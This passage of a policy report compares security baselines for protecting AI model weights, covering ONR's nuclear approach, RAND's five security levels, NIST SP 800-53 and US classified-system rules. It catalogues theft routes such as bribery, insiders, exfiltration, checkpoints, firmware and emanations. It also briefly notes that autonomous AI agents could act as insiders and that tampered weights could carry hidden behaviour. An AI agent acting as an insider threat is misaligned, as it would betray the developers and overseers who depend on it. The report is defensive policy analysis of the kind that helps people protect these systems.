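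Nuclear security deals with this by publishing only part of the standard. Anyone can read ONR's principles, but ONR gives the annexes that set out the required outcomes and postures only to people who need them and can protect them. Firms' plans are sensitive too, since a site's plan has to state how many police officers and guards are normally there. ONR suggests that smaller firms refer to potential targets by codes such as "01a" in the main document and put the details in a separate annex.

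This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the standard is strict enough or whether a firm meets it, so they have to trust ONR. A secret baseline would also be hard to judge against HSE's conditions, which call for a clear scope and specific instructions.

Much of a baseline for model weights could still be public. Good encryption protects a file even if the thief knows the method, as long as the key stays secret. A rule that two people must approve every copy also remains useful even if an attacker has read it. Details such as alarm thresholds and unrepaired weaknesses are more dangerous to reveal. A developer could keep those in a confidential plan for an independent assessor to read, while the public baseline described the general controls and the kind of attacker they should withstand.

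### Threats that governments know more about

An AI developer may not know what a foreign intelligence service can do, but governments may have secret information about this. In the nuclear industry, the design basis threat gives firms the government's conclusions in a form they can use. ONR also decides who in the industry can hold national security clearance, so firms have staff who can work with protected information.

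The official description can't cover every new development, so ONR expects firms to collect their own threat intelligence from government and other sources. ONR accepts that this can be expensive. The effort should reflect the threats a firm faces and the harm an attack could do.

The Secretary of State can also issue security directions to firms in response to certain urgent threats, though ONR expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances. Such a direction could let a firm act on a warning without seeing all the intelligence behind it.

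This answer relies on a close, legally defined relationship between the industry and the state. AI developers would need a similar arrangement. They would have to share information as well as receive it, because they know more than a government does about how their systems store and move the weights, though the government may know more about the attackers. The arrangement would be harder for companies with data centres in several countries, since each government could describe a different threat.

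### Controls that expire

Attackers learn from the controls they meet, whereas silica dust does not become harder to suppress when workshops start using water. ONR notes that attackers may improve their capabilities to defeat security technology, so it treats continuous improvement as central. Firms should always consider further improvements, even if their standards are already high.

HSE does not expect standards to keep rising for their own sake. That makes sense where the hazard stays the same, but in security a firm that leaves its controls unchanged may become less safe each year.

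The government reviews the design basis threat annually and revises it every three years. ONR expects firms to review their plans every year and, less often, to carry out a deeper review against modern standards. If something important changes between reviews, ONR can order a firm to submit a new plan.

This may still be too slow for AI developers, who can train several generations of models in three years. The approval process could also cause delays. Nuclear firms normally need ONR's approval before they change their security arrangements, although ONR lets them develop procedures for making minor changes without a formal assessment each time. A developer that discovers a serious software flaw may need to fix it within hours. Any similar system for model weights would have to let developers make urgent repairs first and explain them afterwards.

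A required outcome, such as keeping out a particular kind of attacker, goes out of date more slowly than a list of controls. But it is useful only if someone keeps testing whether the controls still work against that attacker.

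## RAND's five security levels

For nuclear firms, the government describes the attacker in a design basis threat. The nearest public equivalent for AI is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which describes five classes of attacker and defines a security level to match each one, from SL1 to SL5. It also lists the measures a developer would probably need at each level. RAND wanted AI companies and policymakers to share an understanding of how much protection a given set of measures provides. Theft was already a practical concern, since at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

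### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts, and four more had worked at such companies before. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six people from the wider security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND also drew on academic papers, official documents and reports of past attacks.

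With the experts' help, RAND sorted attackers into five classes and listed 38 ways someone might steal weights. These range from exploiting out-of-date software and tricking staff out of their passwords to bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's equipment and breaking into a building. RAND normally listed a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully. It also included a few because several experts said they knew of unpublished cases, and some because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge.

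The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protection.

RAND used these scores to assign measures to levels. A measure against a particular attack method goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 for the third, and a programme against insider threats first appears at SL3. Planting a trained candidate in a company's workforce scores 1 for the first three classes, 3 for the fourth and 5 for the fifth, so measures against it belong at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods are similarly out of reach for the first three classes but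 not for the top two.

This cut-off is lenient, because a score of 1 can still mean a 20 per cent chance of success. An attacker who made five independent attempts with that chance would succeed at least once about 67 per cent of the time. The odds should be lower against a firm with better than basic protection, and RAND adjusted the lists with the experts instead of applying the rule mechanically. But a developer that expects repeated attacks may need some measures from the next level up.

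The scores are also rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions, not a mathematical average. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about spying, physical break-ins and what the most capable states can do. Many national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases would be too low.

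### The attacker behind each level

| Level | Attack to withstand | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
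| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists for years | Up to $1 billion |

The budget covers one operation and excludes resources the attacker already has. At SL4 and SL5, those resources include a state's hacking tools, legal protection and ability to intercept communications. An intelligence service can therefore do much more with $10 million than a new criminal group can.

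The levels refer to types of operations rather than to the countries that run them. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful get the highest priority. Defending against the same intelligence service could therefore require SL4 or SL5, depending on how much priority it gave to stealing the weights.

RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money and hacking expertise than a syndicate but already has access. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

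No level offers complete protection. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the corresponding class of attackers. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

### The measures at each level

RAND calls its list of measures for each level a benchmark. The lists are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 would also have everything in SL1 to SL3. SL1 is mostly basic security practices, such as sensible passwords and regular software updates. The table gives examples from the other four levels.

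| Level | Protecting the files | Staff and premises | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights stay encrypted on servers, never on laptops | Staff log in with physical security keys | Not specified |
| SL3 | Staff use the weights only through systems that make copying hard | At most 20 people can make copies; all employees have background checks | 2 |
| SL4 | Hardware caps the amount of data that can leave | About 100 security staff; no phones or laptops near the servers | 4 |
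| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that run the model but cannot release its weights | Armed guards; nobody works on the system alone | 8 |

A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. The number of layers rises because state attackers may know of many unpatched software flaws and could break through several layers at once.

At SL3, even trusted staff can no longer read the weight files directly. In one of the arrangements RAND suggests, researchers run programs on the server that holds the weights, and the server's total output is limited to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 20 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take a century. But a thief could shrink the copy to a quarter of its size by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, or take only part of the model.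 RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful information is at most a tenth of the files' size, which would lower the limit to 2 gigabytes a year.

SL4 extends the cap to every continuous connection, at perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size a year, and enforces it with hardware such as low-capacity cables. The experts argued heatedly about this kind of cap. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Under a 5 per cent cap, a group of servers that held a two-terabyte model and sent customers a billion words a day, at about six bytes a word, would use up its yearly 100 gigabytes in 17 days. RAND says that setting the right threshold needs more research.

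Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that other software cannot read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

At SL5, a developer would probably train its model on an isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes of data a month could leave that network. To serve customers, it would move the weights into sealed devices modelled on the hardware that guards very sensitive encryption keys. These would answer requests but have no means of sending out the weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI, and many design questions remained open.

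The higher levels are also based partly on government rules. SL3 includes NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. SL4 adds controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, a demanding set of requirements for cloud services used by the US government. SL5 includes protection equivalent to that of Top Secret intelligence, but not official accreditation.

### How soon a developer could reach them

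RAND (2024) thought that AI companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritized them. The urgent recommendations included keeping the weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access and hiring outsiders to attempt realistic attacks. Most of them belong to SL2 or SL3, and the leading companies had not yet fully adopted them.

SL4 would be harder. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not provide the required isolation, and a developer might have to change how it sets up its data centres.

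According to RAND, no developer could achieve SL5 in 2024, because none could defend a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. RAND suggested that the missing measures might take another five years and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

Sella Nevo, the lead author, wants the American government to speed this up. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year national programme, because no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against an attack that a state treats as a top priority. The programme would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence.

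The government would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot data centres that run models but don't train them. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and operate them with private partners, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Every quarter, teams led by intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them with methods that commercial testers cannot replicate.

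Nevo argues that companies will not invest enough on their own. A company bears only part of the harm that a theft would cause, and one that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't. HSE's rule addresses both problems, since it counts preventing harm to other people as part of a measure's benefit and sets the same minimum for every firm. But SL5 requires some equipment that doesn't exist yet. HSE considers technical feasibility before it recognises a practice, so SL5 could become a baseline only after someone had developed that equipment.

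The sprint would make SL5 available to developers without requiring them to use it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a private task force of around 40 people with the same aim, which hoped to make SL5 available to American AI companies by about mid-2028. The task force has since produced a draft standard.

### A target and a list of measures

Each level specifies the attacker that a system should withstand and gives a preliminary list of measures that should be roughly enough to do so. RAND says the lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. A developer could therefore reach a level without following its list exactly, or implement every listed measure and still fall short.

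HSE's conditions give different results for the target and the list:

| HSE's condition | Target | List of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Outside recognition | RAND is not a duty-holder, but it has no power to recognise good practice | The same, and RAND does not offer it as a standard |
| Clear scope | The attacker is clear, but not which models need which level | Theft of the weights of large models; sabotage is outside it |
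| Risk, cost and feasibility weighed | No | Partly, with no published costs |
| Engineering before procedures | Leaves the method open | Largely met |
| Specific enough to follow | An outcome, not instructions | Mostly, though many figures are only examples |
| Kept current | Needs few changes | Dates from 2024 |

Cost is the most serious gap. RAND asked the experts to consider expense and lost productivity when they recommended measures, but it published no prices. It assigned each measure to a level mainly by which attacker it would stop, and did not work out whether the protection was worth the money.

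Agreement among experts can partly make up for this, and they largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, they differed over details, such as whether to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed fundamentally. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

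RAND's evidence provides a good case for ruling out arguments about the cost of SL2 measures, and a reasonable case for doing the same at SL3. The case is weak at SL4 and SL5, where the experts could not agree on what the most disruptive measures would cost or achieve.

The lists follow HSE's preference for engineering controls more closely. At SL2, a developer has to either prevent copies of the weights that break its storage rules or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a few central places and enforces its rules through software wherever it can, for example by disabling USB ports instead of telling staff not to use them. At SL4, it builds the critical safeguards into hardware, because a state attacker may have found a way around the software.

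The measures needed to reach a security level can grow even if the level's definition stays the same. Ten professionals with $1 million can do more damage if AI helps them find software flaws, and Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-funded attackers in this way. A developer that had adopted every SL3 measure in 2024 might therefore no longer be at SL3. RAND expected its lists of measures to need corrections, especially to the measures specific to AI.

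The target also makes it easier to test whether a substitute is equivalent to a listed measure, because the developer could try to show that its system still withstood the same attacker. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants an elite outside team to attack the system with access to its design, its code and an employee's login. If the team failed, that would be better evidence of security than the developer's own estimate, though not proof. The substitute would have to block the same route of attack as the measure it replaced, because excellent protection against hackers does not compensate for weak protection against bribery.

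### Which level is the minimum

RAND leaves it to others to decide which level a developer has to reach. It says the choice depends on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get similar abilities elsewhere.

According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Nevo said that a Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5 only for protection against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. The security level needed depends on the likely thief as well as the value of the model.

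In nuclear security, ONR's categories link the material a firm holds to the security outcome the firm must achieve. A baseline for model weights would need a similar table linking models to security levels. If tests showed that a model could help a small group carry out a deadly attack, terrorists and criminals would want it, which suggests at least SL3. If a model could give a state a military advantage, the table might require SL4 or SL5. A model no better than those anyone can download might need little protection. Someone would have to decide which test results put a model in each row, and move models between rows as downloadable models improved.

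The choice also determines which measures a developer can reject because of cost. If SL3 were the minimum, a developer would have to meet it regardless of cost, then consider the SL4 measures and reject only those whose cost was grossly disproportionate. If SL4 were the minimum, the developer could not reject any of those measures because of cost.

Developers would need to know years in advance which level they must meet. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. But a developer that must move up several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest work early. Under HSE's rule for new plant, a developer planning a data centre would also have to choose a level for models it had not yet trained.

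### Theft of know-how

A thief might also steal the methods behind a model. In July 2026, RAND extended its scale to these "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of 20 experts and identifies 44 methods of attack, 38 of them carried over from the work on weights. It keeps the five classes of attacker and defines five further levels for protecting insights. A developer would first secure its weights to an appropriate level and then add the measures for insights.

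Insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a model needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method could improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

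These insights are also harder to protect than weights. Weights are large files that a developer can keep on a few servers, whereas an important idea may be short enough to explain in a conversation. Limiting the flow of data does little to stop an employee from describing it at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the fourth level, a developer would also restrict foreign travel and review what its staff publish. The fifth level includes on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work on these insights. The two highest levels might be impossible to reach without government help.

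Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which insights deserve protection. A developer could reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights if it thought the weights were the more likely target.

A baseline that covers only weights would be most useful against criminals and terrorists, who could run a stolen model but probably could not train one. A state with large data centres could steal the methods instead and train a similar model. If a developer spent heavily to bring its weights to SL5 but left its research notes on ordinary laptops, such a state might still get much of what it wanted.

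## The NIST SP 800-53 control catalogue

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls for computer systems in general, whereas RAND wrote its lists for AI developers. No government requires anyone to follow RAND's lists, but American federal agencies must apply a minimum set of controls from SP 800-53. NIST describes its guidelines as nonregulatory; the requirement comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a White House budget circular. Separate rules apply to national security systems, and private companies can choose whether to use the catalogue.

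The catalogue has 1,000 controls in 20 families, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). The controls cover subjects such as access, staff vetting, buildings and suppliers. No organisation is expected to apply them all, so NIST also publishes a method for choosing among them. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues found no equivalent catalogue for AI and recommended that NIST or an industry body write one.

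### From a harm rating to a list of controls

The method in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) starts with the harm a breach could do. An organisation rates each system low, moderate or high for three kinds of failure: someone reads or copies the information (confidentiality), someone alters it (integrity), or people can't use it when they need it (availability). The system's overall rating is the highest of the three.

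Each rating has a matching list of controls, called a NIST control baseline. The organisation then tailors the list to its circumstances. It may also apply an overlay, a published set of additions and changes for a particular use. The SL5 draft standard is one such overlay.

A developer might have an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities that its staff use every day for coding. A thief could use the model to attack hospitals or power companies, so the developer would probably rate confidentiality high. Someone who altered the weights could plant hidden behaviour, which suggests a rating of at least moderate for integrity. If an outage would only delay some work, availability might be rated low. The system as a whole would then be rated high, because it takes the highest of the three ratings.

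Another developer might rate the same model moderate. The federal standard behind the ratings defines low, moderate and high as limited, serious, and severe or catastrophic harm. A company that thought mainly of its own losses might call the harm from a theft serious, because it could help a competitor catch up by several months. NIST also counts harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, which should push the rating up. But nobody can measure in advance what a thief would do with a model. The best evidence comes from the developer's own tests, and a higher rating costs the developer more.

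The rating doesn't depend on an estimate of the yearly chance of theft, which is an advantage over HSE's cost-benefit formula. It also doesn't depend on who the thief might be. Because high is the top rating, a system that must never go offline starts with the same list of controls as one whose contents a foreign intelligence service wants.

Tailoring can correct some of this. Emergency power, for example, supports only availability, because a power cut may stop work but doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights. The developer could drop this control if it had rated availability low and a risk assessment supported the decision.

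### What the high list leaves out

NIST states which conditions it did not build into the lists. Two of them are the presence of insider threats and of advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers, often working for a state, who stay inside a network for a long time. An organisation that faces either will probably need more controls. The developer of a leading model faces both, and several controls that would help it are missing even from the high list:

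| Control | Moderate list | High list |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt stored information (SC-28(1)) | Yes | Yes |
| Give each user the least access needed (AC-6) | Yes | Yes |
| Watch accounts for unusual use (AC-2(12)) | No | Yes |
| Prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data (SC-7(10)) | No | No |
| Require two people to approve an action (AC-3(2)) | No | No |
| Stop information leaking through stray signals (PE-19) | No | No |
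| Post guards continuously (PE-3(3)) | No | No |

The catalogue also has a control for an insider threat programme, which is not in any of the three lists because it applies to the whole organisation.

A developer could therefore apply every control in NIST's high baseline and still have no specific control against the removal of data. It would have many controls that make theft harder, such as restricted access and isolated components. But it would have a two-person rule for copying the weights, or a limit on outgoing data, only if it chose to add one.

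### How much the organisation fills in

Most controls state a function and leave the details open. In a draft outline that adapts the least-access control to AI, NIST (2026) tells an organisation to authorise "the minimum set of access rights for users, services, models, and pipelines", but the organisation decides what the minimum is. A developer with 3,000 staff might decide that 20 of them need to be able to copy the weights, or 400, and could claim to have met the control either way, whereas RAND's list for SL3 sets the limit at 20.

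Other controls contain blanks, which NIST calls parameters, for the organisation to fill in. One is how often to scan for software flaws. The chosen value becomes part of the control, so the same control gives very different protection if the organisation scans every day rather than every year.

Where the catalogue leaves values open, a customer or regulator can set them for everyone. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets many of them in its High requirements, which also add controls to NIST's high baseline. RAND included protection equivalent to FedRAMP High in SL4, along with measures designed for weights, such as hardware that limits how much data can leave. A cloud provider with FedRAMP High approval would therefore have only part of what RAND recommends at that level.

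### Cost enters before the minimum is fixed

HSE expects a firm to meet good practice before arguing about cost, whereas under NIST's method cost can affect which controls make up the minimum. NIST describes a control baseline as "a starting point from which controls or enhancements may be removed", and includes cost, schedule and performance among the considerations for choosing controls.

Suppose a control on the high list would cost a developer $30 million. Under HSE's rule, the developer would have to install it or show that an alternative left the risk no greater. Under NIST's method, the developer could decide the control was not cost-effective and choose a compensating control. NIST intends such a substitute to provide "equivalent or comparable protection". Equivalent protection would satisfy HSE, but "comparable" is looser, and NIST lets the organisation accept the risks that come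 with the substitute.

NIST also allows manual procedures in place of automated controls where automation is not cost-effective, whereas HSE prefers engineering to procedures. In one of NIST's examples, a small organisation uses more frequent audits, extra training or stricter vetting instead of dividing sensitive tasks between several people. HSE would accept this only if it did not increase the risk, whatever the size of the firm.

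Federal agencies need some of this flexibility because they run everything from payroll databases to weather satellites, and a control that suits one system could stop another from working. NIST also requires an organisation to account for every control on its list, record why it removed any of them and get approval from its responsible officials. An organisation may not remove controls that the law requires, and the White House budget office can forbid agencies to tailor particular controls.

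These limits would be weaker at a private AI developer that used the catalogue voluntarily. The official who approved removing an expensive control would work for the company that saved the money, and no law would require the company to keep any of the controls.

Someone outside the company could restore HSE's order by doing the tailoring. A regulator could consult developers and security specialists, weigh the costs once, and publish the result as an overlay for model weights. A developer could still show that a control was irrelevant to its systems or offer an equivalent, but it could no longer remove a control because of its cost.

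### What is different about AI data centres

An overlay would also have to deal with equipment that NIST did not consider when it chose the lists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares SP 800-53 and other widely used standards with the design of data centres that train leading models. It finds that many existing controls still apply, but that none of the most commonly used standards was designed for AI training.

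One gap is monitoring. Security staff can inspect much of the traffic in an office network as it passes, but the volume may make inspection infeasible in a training cluster, where thousands of chips constantly exchange data. If 10,000 chips each send 50 gigabytes a second, the network carries 500 terabytes a second. A thief's copy of a two-terabyte model would equal only four milliseconds of that traffic, so it would be very hard to spot inside the cluster.

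A copy of the weights still has to leave the data centre, though, and the connections to the outside carry far less data than those between chips. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication from July, mentions that some high-security centres could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. This is close to RAND's cap on outgoing data, and it doesn't require inspecting every message between chips.

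The baselines also do not address the cost of containment. The usual response to a suspected break-in is to disconnect the affected machines, but if a training cluster costs $100,000 an hour, leaving it idle for a three-day investigation costs $7.2 million, and the alarm may be false. The person on duty therefore has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, even though a thief may be copying files in the meantime. A baseline could settle this in advance by stating which alarms require a shutdown. SP 800-53 has a control for disabling a system automatically, but it is not on any of the three lists.

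Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals, known as emanations, from which someone nearby may be able to recover information. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified settings, data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against this. The problem matters mainly for developers that expect a state to attack them, since few criminals would use this method when easier ones were available.

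During long training runs, developers also regularly save the model's current weights as checkpoints so that they can resume after a fault. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, but existing standards don't adequately cover access to these files. A developer might guard the finished weights carefully but leave last week's checkpoint on an ordinary storage system.

Another route is the management network, which administrators use to restart machines and update their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. An attacker who gets into this network could spread across the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson explain that malicious firmware can also survive when staff wipe a machine and reinstall its operating system. They also treat autonomous AI agents as possible insiders that staff vetting doesn't address.

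Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres still lack their own established security standards and best practices. This is significant in a NIST publication because NIST would be one of the bodies most likely to know of any. Their draft won't fill the gap by itself, since it offers a threat analysis and basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines and leaves buildings and staff to a separate project.

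The Foundation for American Innovation advises developers to start with the high NIST control baseline, record where a control doesn't fit an AI cluster, and find a substitute for it. This is much like HSE's approach to new technology.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is developing overlays for AI, a project it introduced in an August 2025 concept paper as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). In October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), though the project still covers ordinary AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a September executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

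NIST plans overlays for organisations that use generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents and groups of agents, and one for AI developers. It wants the overlays to address model weights, among other components. An overlay can select controls from anywhere in the catalogue, reword them and fill in their blanks, so it could correct most of the weaknesses described above.

The overlay for AI developers does not exist yet. NIST has issued only the concept paper and, in January 2026, an annotated outline of the overlay for using predictive AI. The outline's two examples are software that predicts when machines will need repair and software that screens job applicants. Neither example has much in common with guarding the weights of a leading model.

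NIST plans to make the developer overlay the fourth of five reports. It describes the overlay as a mapping between the catalogue and two existing documents, one on secure software development for generative AI and a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST planned to release drafts of the first two reports by the end of June 2026, but its project page still listed neither on 20 October. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

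The outline also starts from a lower rating than many developers would need. NIST assumes that the AI system is rated moderate and that the organisation has already implemented NIST's moderate control baseline. That may be reasonable for repair schedules. If NIST kept the assumption for developers, a company that rated its weights high would have to add the missing controls itself, including monitoring accounts for unusual use. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

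More encouragingly, the outline includes the control against exfiltration, even though it is on none of NIST's three lists. NIST evidently considers the control relevant even to modest AI systems. So far, NIST plans to explain how the control applies to AI, rather than set a number such as a limit on outgoing data.

Even a finished overlay would be optional, since NIST says that organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. An overlay could become a baseline in HSE's sense only if somebody other than NIST required it.

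### When new knowledge dates a control

The moderate and high lists both include encryption of stored files and network traffic. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to such methods, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

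An instruction to encrypt the weights is still sound, but some of the methods that used to satisfy it may no longer be good enough. If a baseline names a method, an assessor can easily check compliance, but the method may suddenly become obsolete. Requiring only encryption would keep the baseline current for longer, but developers couldn't tell from it when to switch methods. A sensible compromise would be to refer to a separate list of approved methods that can be updated quickly.

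Like the two better-informed employers in the Baker case, the companies knew about the weaknesses before most of the people who rely on the affected methods. AI developers may often be in this position. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two other attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model, one of them on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affects systems in use.

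### How the catalogue fares against HSE's conditions

The high NIST control baseline is the natural one to test, since a very capable model would probably have a high rating:

| HSE's condition | High NIST control baseline |
|---|---|
| Outside recognition | Strong for federal systems, none for model weights |
| Clear scope | Clear, but it does not assume insiders or advanced persistent threats |
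| Risk, cost and feasibility weighed | Partly, because each organisation weighs cost again when it tailors the list |
| Engineering before procedures | No fixed order, and procedures can replace automation that costs too much |
| Specific enough to follow | Often not until someone fills in the blanks |
| Kept current | NIST reviews the lists with public comment, but the present ones date from 2020 |

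NIST's process has an advantage over RAND's because it draws on a much wider group than the 32 experts RAND interviewed. Civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services helped write the lists, and any change must go through public review. HSE settles what counts as good practice through a similar discussion.

A regulator could recognise the high list as the minimum for model weights now and forbid developers to remove controls because of cost. This would require the ordinary protections, such as encryption, restricted access and monitored accounts. But any control missing from the list would count as a further measure, which a developer could refuse if the cost was grossly disproportionate. One such control is a limit on outgoing data, which may do more than any ordinary control to stop someone copying a two-terabyte file. Unless the regulator added this limit to the minimum,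 a developer could weigh the cost of the limit against its own estimate of the chance of theft.

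## Accreditation rules for classified systems

The US government's rules for classified systems start from NIST's catalogue of controls but, unlike NIST's own lists, are written for systems that face insiders and skilled intruders working for a state. They also cover the people who use a system and the room it stands in. A named official must approve the system in writing before anyone may use it. Officials used to call this approval accreditation and now mostly call it authorization.

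Several federal bodies set the rules. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, sets the controls in its instruction CNSSI 1253. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) covers the intelligence agencies with one directive for computer systems (ICD 503) and another for rooms (ICD 705). The Pentagon has rules for military systems, contractors and cloud services.

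### From a rating to a signature

An intelligence agency that wants to run an AI model with secret weights must rate the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability under CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), much as it would under NIST's method. But CNSS keeps the three ratings separate instead of using only the highest, as NIST does. A system rated high for confidentiality and low for availability therefore gets strict controls against theft and lighter ones against power cuts, and the agency then has fewer irrelevant controls to remove.

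Whoever owns the information sets its rating, even if another organisation runs the system. Managers may not change the rating to save money on controls.

The agency then takes the matching list of controls. CNSS built its lists by adding controls to NIST's and filling in some of the blanks that NIST leaves. CNSS assumes that insider threats exist and that advanced persistent threats are targeting these systems and may already be inside them, but it describes its lists as the minimum protection against such attackers. The lists do not cover the special needs of classified information, so the agency has to add a separate overlay for them.

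The agency can tailor the list, but only on grounds of risk. It may remove a control if the system doesn't face the risk that the control addresses, or use a substitute if it can't install the original. If the agency lacks the money or staff for a control, the control must stay on the list as a known gap, and the agency must record the gap and the risk it creates.

An assessor then tests whether the controls work. In the intelligence agencies, the authorizing official appoints this assessor, who is not allowed to approve the system. The official receives the security plan, the test results and a schedule for fixing the weaknesses, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

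The rules for that decision are in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, the version of ICD 503 signed in October 2024. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse, and must give the reasons in writing. If a breach of the system could do severe or catastrophic harm, the official may not leave the decision to a deputy. An official who accepts a high or critical remaining risk on such a system must also notify the intelligence community's chief information officer, partly because the agencies' systems are connected, so a risk one agency accepts is in effect a risk to the others.

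The approval may expire on a set date or continue for as long as monitoring gives the official enough information to keep judging the risk.

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out the Pentagon's version of this process. In September 2025 the department, now calling itself the Department of War, announced a replacement meant to monitor systems continuously. The department said the old framework relied too much on static checklists and manual work, left systems vulnerable to sophisticated attackers and slowed the delivery of new systems. The defence association AFCEA reported that the new policy was a two-page outline and that a government shutdown had delayed its implementation plan. The department's official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, still included the 2022 framework in September 2026.

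### Cleared staff, shielded rooms and separate networks

ICD 705 requires more than the locks, cameras and guards found in commercial data centres because it covers rooms for sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that even people with a Top Secret clearance can see only with additional approval. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main requirements. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with soundproofing to keep people outside from overhearing conversations. Sensors must cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock the material in approved containers when they leave, or within five minutes if it stays out. The directive also covers shielding against stray electronic signals.

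Companies that hold classified information must follow the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), codified at 32 CFR part 117. An employee needs a clearance, and the government decides who gets one. Investigators check a person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, using government files that a private employer can't normally see. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires the company's security officials to be US citizens in all but exceptional circumstances.

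The company also has continuing duties. *NISPOM in 2026*, a guide for employers from a recruitment site, lists an insider threat programme and a formal self-inspection at least once a year. A senior manager must certify to the government in writing that the company carried out the inspection and corrected the problems it found. The company must report suspected espionage to the FBI. According to a manual from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, DCSA (2020), the company's computer systems go through much the same approval process as an agency's own.

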